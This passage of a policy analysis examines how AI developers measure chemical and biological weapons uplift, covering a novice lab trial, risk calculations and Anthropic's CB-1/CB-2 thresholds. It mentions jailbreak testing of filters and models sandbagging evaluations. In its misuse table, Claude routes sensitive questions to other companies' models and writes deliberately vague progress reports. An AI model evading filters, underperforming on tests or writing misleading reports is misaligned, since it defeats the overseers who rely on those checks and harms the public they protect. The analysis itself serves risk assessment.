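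Some chemical risks come from specialised software rather than from chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a working group report published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, discusses programs that plan how to make a molecule and laboratories that run experiments automatically or by remote control. Together, these could in principle let a user design and make a complex substance without handling the ingredients. Authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. The working group notes that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, so this is mainly a warning about where the technology is going.

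The working group also cites an experiment in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be very toxic. This shows that AI can reduce the expertise needed to find candidate molecules. But their toxicity was only predicted, and the OPCW account does not suggest that a novice could have made them. A test of synthesis and scale-up would examine whether a novice could.

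The main reply to this criticism is that pandemics account for most of the worst-case harm because they can kill on a global scale. This is a good reason to test biology first when money and experts are scarce. But it doesn't follow that a biological test result can stand in for a chemical one, and the case for separate tests doesn't depend on chemical weapons being as destructive as a pandemic.

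A proxy is useful only if its results tend to correlate with the results it replaces. In the July trial, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of cases for chemistry but only 19% for biology. A developer that had used biology as its guide would have underestimated the quality of the chemical advice. Different experts graded the two fields, and one panel may have been stricter, so the true gap could be smaller. The model did not provide material uplift in either field, so the biological result would still have led to the right conclusion about uplift.

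Past plots are another reason to take chemical weapons seriously. The records that Gupta and colleagues used contain more than four times as many chemical plots as biological ones. Eleven of the chemical plots caused at least 100 casualties, and none of the biological plots did, although a biological attack could be far worse.

### When one category is still useful

A shared category works best for rules and safeguards that do not depend on how much a model helps. Anthropic still uses "CBRN" when it describes its Usage Policy, which prohibits all four kinds of weapon. The company can prohibit customers from building radiological weapons without first measuring radiological uplift.

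Many protections also work for more than one kind of weapon, so building them separately for each would waste effort. The OPCW working group concluded that measures like those proposed for AI tools in biology may also suit companies that sell software for planning chemical synthesis. These measures include checking who users are and why they want access, screening requests for prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

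Researchers can also reuse parts of a test for different weapons. Gupta and colleagues used the same stages for chemical and biological attacks, and the same pool of operational experts for all four kinds of weapon, because the problems of avoiding the police are similar for each. They needed different technical experts for chemistry and biology, but largely the same specialists could judge radiological and nuclear plans.

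A law has to establish which dangers a company must address, and it can reasonably list several together even if AI does not increase them equally. Anthropic keeps the meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its own policy separate from the definitions in laws such as California's SB 53, which it addresses in other documents. A company can therefore comply with a broad legal definition and still report its test results separately for each kind of weapon.

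Even a safeguard that covers several kinds of weapon needs to be tested on each kind. Anthropic pays outside hackers to try to bypass the filters on its more capable models, and an average of more than 100 took part each month after May 2025. According to Anthropic, they are allowed to test the filters with only eight harmful questions, all of them biological. If the filters withstand those attempts, that is evidence that they would block questions about biological weapons, but much weaker evidence that they would block questions about chemical ones.

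## A laboratory trial with novices and the step from uplift to risk

Before 2026, researchers had published only very small studies of novices using AI in a working laboratory, such as those with ten people at Los Alamos and eight at Anthropic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, is one of the senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of three funders, and staff from six developers helped design and run the trial. The researchers consulted their funders on parts of the design but kept control of it.

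### How the trial worked

The participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. All received four hours of training in using chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

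Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless and the tasks did not connect to form a real project. The researchers set only the goals. Participants had to find a procedure themselves and pick the right materials from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones, and they could try again as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

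The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

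The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, on 21 of them, more people completed the step with AI than without it. These results overlap, because anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

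More than half of the novices without AI grew the cells, though the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. Anthropic saw the same thing in its small trial in 2024.

### What nine completions can show

Nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that a trial of this size would detect nine times in ten. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected rates of 12% and 27%.

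When success is this rare, even a large effect is easy to miss. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the planned test to find a significant difference. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

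Because so few people had finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may have had no effect or made success slightly less likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

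The 1.4× estimate also applies to a single task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by that much at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.9 times as high. For the three core tasks in the trial, the same model gives a lower estimate of 1.3×, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A real project would have many more steps, and the trial cannot show how small gains would combine across them.

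A non-significant result is useful only if it excludes an effect that would matter. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that overlooking a real effect is worse in this field than raising a false alarm. They want researchers to decide beforehand how much uplift would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, and then test whether the data exclude an effect that large.

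The Active Site researchers did not set such a limit, but one can be applied afterwards. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling. The interval for the difference between the rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. The trial is therefore reassuring if the concern is that AI would enable another 10% of novices to succeed. It is much less reassuring if the concern is that AI would double a low success rate, which could still mean many more capable people if the group is large.

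### Newer models and more skilful users

The trial tested models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Their records give some idea of where a better model would help. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first order sooner, but were no quicker to order the right things. The researchers note that newer AI tools built for biology make significantly fewer errors in this kind of analysis.

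The participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Up to 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs of the cells were an obvious thing to ask about. But participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed much. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual skills are easier to copy from a video than from a written description. A model with more knowledge of biology would not necessarily be better at teaching those skills.

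### Which attacker the trial resembles

The trial's conditions match a particular attacker, a novice with a fully equipped laboratory, all the necessary materials in stock, about 156 hours to work and nobody to ask for help. Nobody designed these conditions as a full threat model.

A novice without a laboratory would do worse than the participants, with or without AI. The trial did not test whether a model helps someone set up a laboratory or obtain materials. Participants could read online forums but could not post questions or email anyone. A real attacker, however, could do both under a false pretext. People without AI could also get help this way, so the model's own contribution might be smaller than in the trial.

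Time could matter even more. The sessions add up to about four weeks of full-time work, and many participants were still partway through when the trial ended. For an attacker who gives up after two months, the completion rate is the right measure, and AI did not improve it. An attacker prepared to continue for a year might eventually benefit from making faster progress, as the AI group did. The data therefore give more cause for worry about a persistent novice than an impatient one, but a label such as "CBRN uplift" covers both.

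### Should the tests use novices at all?

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people, because past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attempted to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States was a scientist who worked on anthrax. In its post *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also expects that the first people to cause biological harm with AI would be people who could almost have done it anyway, rather than complete novices. Anthropic's September 2026 report about scientists it had blocked from Claude is consistent with that view.

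Critics also argue that trained people benefit from a new capability before novices do, because they know what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer. If developers wait until novices succeed in a trial, trained attackers may already have had the same help for a long time. They therefore see uplift for experts as the early warning, because the danger is already widespread by the time novices gain uplift.

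History supports this position less than it seems to. If biological weapons are too difficult for untrained people, we would expect past attackers to have had training. But the worry is that AI might remove this barrier, so future attackers need not resemble past ones. The record is also more mixed than the two best-known cases suggest. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a database with 13 cases of people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Only about half of them appear to have had a degree in science or engineering.

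Researchers also have good reasons to keep testing novices. Novices far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in their success rate could produce many more capable people. They also have the most to gain, because some experts and well-equipped groups can probably make dangerous viruses already. And they are easier to study. Researchers can randomly divide 153 beginners into two similar groups, but experts vary more, since the term covers both a recent graduate and a virologist with twenty years of experience. Researchers could address this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's two results.

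Developers need evidence about both groups, but which is more useful to test first depends on how capable the model is. Righetti's calculation, later in this section, can be used to estimate this roughly.

### SecureBio's case for cheap tests

A trial like Active Site's takes too long to repeat for every model. SecureBio estimates that an uplift study with enough participants costs millions of dollars. Developing a set of test questions costs tens or hundreds of thousands, and running it on each new model then costs much less. SecureBio expects that researchers might manage one large trial a year. Between trials, developers have to use other evidence to make decisions about new models.

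SecureBio ranks the available evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest:

1. theoretical arguments, including interviews with experts and forecasts;
2. tests of the model itself, from multiple-choice questions to long tasks in a simulated research environment;
3. trials that measure what people achieve in a real laboratory with and without AI;
4. actual attacks or near misses that involved AI.

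Evidence from the fourth tier would come too late to prevent harm, and investigators might still struggle to prove that the attacker would have failed without AI. In the third tier, SecureBio considers only the Active Site trial large enough, so the second tier is the main source of evidence on most models. Developers can repeat these tests cheaply and use the results to compare one model with the next.

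Low scores are more informative than high ones because they can help rule out a dangerous capability. A model may score high because its training data included the answers, or because it is good at exam questions, even if it can't guide someone through laboratory work. In the Active Site trial, researchers chose models partly for their strong results on ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and the Virology Capabilities Test, but participants who used the models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who did not.

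SecureBio accepts that a low score rules out little if testers have not drawn out the model's full ability, or if the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed. It also concedes the critics' main point, that "the linkage between eval performance and harm potential is poorly understood" at present. It adds that a model's usefulness in biology may jump suddenly at a level of performance that nobody can predict from test scores. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts also find uplift hard to quantify, because of uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge.

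SecureBio proposes strengthening the link by looking for "correlates of uplift", test results that predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists use immune measurements to estimate how well a vaccine protects. Researchers would search the records of a laboratory trial for points where the model helped or misled people, then check whether a cheap test measures the same ability. They could then run that test on every new model. The wrong sequences in the DNA task would be a good place to start, because it is fairly easy to test whether a newer model still makes such mistakes.

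Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more formal version, in which a statistical model predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would run new trials only as occasional checks and for AI models whose predicted uplift is too high. But this kind of prediction requires results from several trials with different AI models, and so far there is only one large laboratory trial. Its participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so its result can't be matched to any one model's benchmark scores.

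SecureBio makes tests of this type and so has an interest in defending them, but its practical argument is sound, since developers cannot postpone every release until a trial is finished. SecureBio also supports the critics' demand for clearer threat models when it notes that even a well-run trial may not convince people who have in mind an attacker unlike its participants. A cheap test calibrated against that trial has the same limitation, because a test that predicts how novices perform may be a poor guide to how much a model helps a trained biologist.

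### From a success rate to expected deaths

Even if researchers established how much a model raises the success rate in the laboratory, a developer would still need to know how many attacks and deaths to expect as a result. Righetti wrote his report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, to develop a method for estimating this.

He calculates the risk for one threat model. A single person or a group of up to five, not under the direction of a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The calculation multiplies six numbers:

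- how many people have the education and money to attempt it;
- what share of them could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
- what share of those would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding the police;
- what share would actually try in a given year;
- how likely a released virus is to cause an epidemic;
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

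Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for three groups. He then repeats the calculation for a future AI model that passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial shows that the model raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, graduates use the model to write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

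The table gives his central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets. The last two rows come from multiplying those central estimates, including a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Graduates in science and engineering | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
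| Could make the virus, today | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Could make the virus, with the future model | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Would try each year, today | 0.3 per million (0.03–3) | 0.03 per million (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 per million (0.003–0.3) |
| Would try each year, with the future model | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
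| Yearly chance of an epidemic, today | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with the future model | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

Righetti's figures for practical obstacles are the share of people who succeed, as his text and arithmetic show. His tables mislabel them as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped".

In the calculation for PhDs today, 20% of 150,000 people could make the virus and 67% of those would overcome the practical obstacles, which leaves about 20,000. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.6%. One release in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic from this group is about 0.12%.

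To allow for uncertainty, Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, varying each estimate. Across all three groups, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) today to about 1% (0.15–13%) with the future model. He assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people (100,000–10 million). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146–35,000) to 14,000 (1,200–305,000). These death figures are medians, and they are lower than the product of the central estimates because a few very deadly outcomes raise an average much more than a median.

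Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are similar to Righetti's but support his only modestly, because the reviewers had read his draft first. The reviewers also disagreed widely, and in several cases two reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

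### How far a single assumption moves the result

The share of people who would try matters as much as anything an AI company can test. Righetti puts it at 0.3 per million a year for biology PhDs, with a range from 0.03 to 3. Varying only this number across that range moves the yearly chance of an epidemic without the future model from about 0.05% to 1.2%. The upper figure, reached without the model, is about the same as his estimate for a world with the model and no safeguards.

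Some assumptions also reinforce each other. In the simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Righetti thinks the two could well rise together, because people may be more willing to try something once they believe they can succeed. His estimate for the future model already includes such an effect by doubling the rate of attempts among graduates and others. Without that doubling, the central figures would give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

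The calculation is also relevant to the dispute over novices. PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk today, although they are by far the smallest group. With the future model, their share falls to about a fifth because many more people can make a virus. Developers should therefore worry mainly about trained attackers until their models can really teach beginners, and then mainly about everyone else.

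One can insert the Active Site result as a rough check. If AI makes the two less trained groups 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and does nothing for PhDs, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.18%, or to 0.23% at the upper end of the trial's interval. Doubling only the PhDs' success rate would raise it from 0.16% to 0.28%. These figures are only indicative, because they apply an estimate for a typical task to the whole process of making a virus. But they suggest that for models of mid-2025, the untested question of how much AI helps trained biologists was at least as important as the trial's question of how much it helps novices.

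Laboratory success also depends on how long people persist. Righetti assumes that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in a month would continue for a year. In a separate survey, the median respondent thought a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining his assumption with the survey, he calculates that 63% of the expected successes come from people who persist for at least a year, whom an eight-week trial can't observe.

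Righetti's calculation leaves out larger groups, states and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so the total biological risk from such a model would be higher. He also estimates that a model which helped people find new viruses would raise expected deaths to about 52,000 a year (4,000–985,000). The ranges are so wide that the totals are not very useful as forecasts. The calculation is mainly useful because a reader who disagrees can identify the number in dispute, change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

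A risk label does not allow this. A laboratory test or trial provides evidence about one of the six numbers, the share of people who could make the virus, and a planning trial such as the one for Opus 4 provides some evidence about the practical obstacles. When a developer summarises the result as "CBRN uplift", it leaves the following unstated:

- which group of people the result applies to, and how large that group is;
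- how many more of them would succeed, and after how much effort;
- how many would get past the obstacles outside the laboratory;
- how many would try, and whether the model itself would encourage them;
- how likely an attack is to spread, and how many people it would kill.

OpenAI's High threshold shows how much the second item matters. AI Lab Watch complained that its wording could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. On Righetti's central estimates, enabling an extra 0.01% of the 20 million graduates to make a virus would add about 0.0003 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, while enabling all of them would add about 3 points. A developer could therefore use the same words for a negligible risk and for one that would justify withholding the model.

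Companies can't supply all of these numbers. More trials could narrow the estimates of laboratory success, and attempts to get past existing controls could show how strong the practical obstacles are. But public records probably omit many foiled or abandoned plots, so they are a poor guide to how many people would try. Righetti expects this number to be among the hardest to estimate, and thinks government agencies with access to private information may be better able to estimate it.

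## Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

In 2026 Anthropic replaced its CBRN thresholds with two narrower ones, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It then rewrote CB-2. The attacker is now described much more fully than under the old label, but the results are not much easier to interpret, because the decisions about novel weapons depend heavily on the opinions of a few experts.

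### CBRN-4 and the trial behind it

Anthropic's older policy had a second CBRN threshold, CBRN-4, above the one that caused the difficulty with Opus 4. It covered models that could give uplift to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, such as North Korea's. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model in late 2025, was below this threshold.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with the conclusion but thought the published evidence was weak. It came mostly from one uplift trial in which people produced written work, and Opus 4.5 was extremely close to the limit Anthropic had set. Greenblatt would have been much less sure from the system card alone, but he also relied on the model's similarity to earlier ones and on outside evidence, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete. He wanted outsiders to review the biology tests because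 readers could learn so little from the published descriptions.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* listed its evidence on novel weapons for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The main results were as follows.

| Test | Comparison | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | People with PhDs: 14% | 60.3% |
| Difficult data-analysis problems in biology | Human baseline: 57.3% | 61.5% |
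| Six short computational biology tasks | A lower and an upper line for each | Above the lower line on all six, above the upper line on three |
| Protocol trial with PhD-level participants | Rule-out at an average of 1.8 or more critical failures | 5.6 critical failures |
| Trial on novel biological workflows | No fixed line | Some reports concerned some experts, none concerned all of them |
| Two days of conversations with experts | No fixed line | Faster and broader research, but no consistent original insight |

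The protocol trial was the only test with a stated rule-out threshold that Opus 4.6 met, and this time the margin was wide. If critical failures occurred independently and at random, an average of 1.8 per protocol would leave about one protocol in six without any, while an average of 5.6 would leave about one in 270. Failures probably cluster in the work of weaker participants, so the real share of protocols without critical failures could be higher.

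A more basic limitation of the trial was that participants had to work out how to reconstruct an existing virus, whereas the danger under assessment was a new weapon. Anthropic conceded the critics' main point about novel weapons when it said that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of the kinds of AI help that would matter most and presented the tests as general indications of risk. It rated the risk low, with substantial uncertainty.

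### Two thresholds, two answers

The February policy left out radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic considered more limited by access to materials. It also separated known weapons from novel ones. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 originally covered significant help with novel weapons for attackers such as moderately resourced teams that already include experts.

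Because the thresholds were separate, Anthropic could report that it was highly uncertain whether Opus 4.6 met the one for known weapons but fairly confident that the model did not meet the one for novel weapons. A single CBRN rating would have hidden this difference. The tests for known weapons were largely no longer useful for ruling anything out. Anthropic's cutoff for two long virology tasks was 80%, and its best models scored 89% and 91%.

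Anthropic assumes that the CB-1 attacker, a non-expert, would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which get past its safeguards on almost any question in the field without making the answers worse. It is less concerned about a trick that works briefly, though it acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

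The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks a single session could matter a great deal, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems. That is true of the biologist in the invented example at the start, who had managed every other step, but much less true of the novice in CB-1. Anthropic's assumption is reasonable for the attacker it describes, but not for a more skilled one.

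### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

In May 2026, Anthropic changed CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy. It explained the change in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces the passage. The table compares the February and May versions.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
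| Actor | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team" |
| What the actor lacks | Not stated | "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" |
| Work | Create or obtain the weapon, and deploy it | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" |
| Harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | "potential for catastrophic harm" |

Version 3.4, which followed in July, keeps the substitution test and sets the level of harm at that of COVID-19 or worse. thezvi quotes the same version from Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. The company's model summaries of 2 October still use CB-1 and CB-2.

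Anthropic says the May change clarifies what it had always meant. It believes that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic made this judgement on its own and did not repeat the earlier analyses.

### A clearer test or a higher bar?

One argument for calling it a clarification is that the old phrase, "significant help", is hard to apply. The experts who questioned Opus 4.6 found that it made research faster and broader. Readers could disagree about whether that is significant help with a weapon or a good literature search. Whether a model can substitute for a specialist is easier to test, at least in principle. Researchers could give one team the model and another team the specialist, set both a harmless design problem, and see whether the first team does as well. In practice this would be difficult, because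 there are very few such specialists.

Substitution also seems to have been part of the original idea. In February, Anthropic compared AI's role in this threat to that of a team of world-class experts who help with hypotheses and design. The current threshold is easier to meet in two respects. The model has to replace one specialist instead of a team, and the harm need only match COVID-19 instead of far exceeding it.

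The threshold for novel weapons requires more help, though. For example, a team might have a 1% chance of developing a novel weapon alone, 10% with the model and 20% with a leading specialist (invented figures). The model makes success ten times as likely, which most people would call significant help. But the team is still only half as likely to succeed as it would be with the specialist, so the model might well not count as a substitute.

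Anthropic's point about its earlier arguments does not settle whether it clarified the threshold or raised it. Any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one, so the earlier arguments would carry over either way. The two readings differ only for a model that gives significant help but cannot replace a specialist.

Such a model may have arrived the following month. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the February wording, that would have nearly amounted to saying that the model crossed the threshold, although the sentence does not specify a novel weapon or damage far beyond COVID-19. Nobody can therefore show that the rewording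 changed the result, but it meant that Anthropic did not have to decide whether this uplift was enough.

The August *Risk Report* kept to the new test. According to Webull, Anthropic did not claim that its models could replace the scarce expertise, and it rated the risk from novel weapons as low while stressing substantial uncertainty. thezvi accepts that a model filling in for a missing specialist is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries that Anthropic now considers no other. A model that helped existing experts work much faster would also be dangerous, and the new wording does not cover it. He also expects developers to change a threshold, or work around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Even so, he thinks Anthropic's release decisions have mostly been good.

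The same report contains a rough estimate of the risk from novel weapons. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic puts the chance that any one threat actor makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplied together, these figures give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten actors.

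Critics can dispute each number in an estimate like this separately, as with Righetti's calculation. thezvi thinks the estimated chances of an attempt and of an accidental release are both too low, and notes that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. By Anthropic's own arithmetic, a model that helped significantly, raising the chance of success from 5% to 10%, would double the risk whether or not it could replace a specialist.

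### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

Claude Mythos Preview, a large jump in capability from Opus 4.6, came out before the rewording. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of its system card, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1 because it offers specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time. This is odd evidence for a threshold about people with basic training, because an expert can use information that a novice cannot. *Section 2*, from the same notes, adds that Anthropic's overall conclusion involved judgement calls, since the model had reached the top of many of the tests. In the card's contents, Anthropic lists several automated tests relevant to CB-1 and only one relevant to CB-2.

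Anthropic (2026) summarizes the reasoning for its later models in its Transparency Hub, a set of public model reports. It says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold for known weapons, CB-1. It treats Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 as over CB-1 because they are more capable than earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as over. CB-1 has become a precautionary label that Anthropic carries over from one model to the next, so it is weak evidence of how much any particular model would help a novice.

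For novel weapons, the judgements depend on what experts found when they worked with the models:

- Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5 on automated tests, but experts found it weak at producing new ideas, poor at strategic judgement and badly calibrated on technical questions. Anthropic held its judgement that the model was below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".
- Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome these weaknesses. It struggled to come up with genuinely new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users missed when they lacked expertise in the area.

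How much the errors that users missed reveal about risk depends on the attacker. A team without a leading specialist might follow a wrong answer for months, so the errors are good evidence that Opus 5.5 cannot replace that person. They are weaker evidence about a team that already has such an expert, who could discard the bad answers and keep the good ones. Teams with experts were the example in the February wording.

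Anthropic also bases its CB-2 decisions for less capable models on its results for stronger ones. It placed Claude Sonnet 5.5 below CB-2 because it was weaker than Opus 5.5 on most tests. It used only automated tests for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, and reasoned that Haiku must be below the threshold because stronger models were. This is a sound way to save effort, but it makes the decisions for the whole series depend on the judgement about the strongest models, which is the least certain.

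The safeguards do not follow the two thresholds exactly. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are all over CB-1 and under CB-2, but Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 broader protections that also restrict biology research with both harmful and beneficial uses. It does the same for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the generally available versions of Mythos 5 and 5.1. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the narrower filters used for Claude Opus 5. Another boundary between CB-1 and CB-2 therefore determines how freely biologists can use a model, and Anthropic has not published it as a threshold.

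In February, Anthropic doubted that safeguards covering every use relevant to novel weapons would be worth the resulting limits on beneficial research. By the summer, it had accepted some of those limits for models that it still placed below CB-2. As with Opus 4, it acted on its doubts about the models' capabilities, but this time it did not change the official designation.

### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

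A group of outside reviewers examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. They objected mainly to how much depended on slow, subjective assessments by a few people. The expert sessions may have involved fewer than ten experts in all, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Tests with so few experts leave wide uncertainty. As a rough calculation, if each expert's session counts as one independent attempt to get specialist-level help from the model and all ten attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% limit. With three failed attempts, it could be as high as 63%. This understates the experts' evidence, because they learn more from a session than whether the attempt succeeded. But a new group of experts could plausibly reach a different view, particularly on chemistry.

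The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. In it, the model has to predict how RNA sequences behave and then design new ones. The model had two hours of computer use and a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), while human participants could spend two to three hours. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150–250 an hour, and estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those prices, two to three hours of a researcher's time would cost $300–750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so the reviewers asked Anthropic to raise it or to show how the score changes as the budget grows.

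A later result is another reason to be cautious about tests of this kind. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Haiku's advantage may be limited to prediction, since it struggled to use its predictions in new designs. But if a small model can beat the strongest one on part of a test, a low score on that part is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

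As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since late May, the month it reworded the threshold. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, but had not disclosed any outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers considered this highly concerning, because Anthropic was already less confident about its conclusion and outsiders can't check expert opinions from a summary.

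### The scientists Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What Claude did | What the filters did |
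|---|---|---|
| Enhancing the chikungunya virus, with work planned at a military institute | Edited later research papers, and wrote code that sent sensitive questions to other companies' models | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the work to older, weaker models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
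| A database of venom toxins and a program to design new ones | Helped build both | Mostly did not block it |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and wrote deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

Unlike the attacker in CB-1, these people were working scientists with institutional support, and some appear to have had access to live viruses. They are closer to the team in CB-2, but Claude acted more like a capable assistant, and there is no sign that it took the place of a rare specialist. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic based this estimate on reading the conversations, so there is no baseline for what the researcher would have achieved without Claude.

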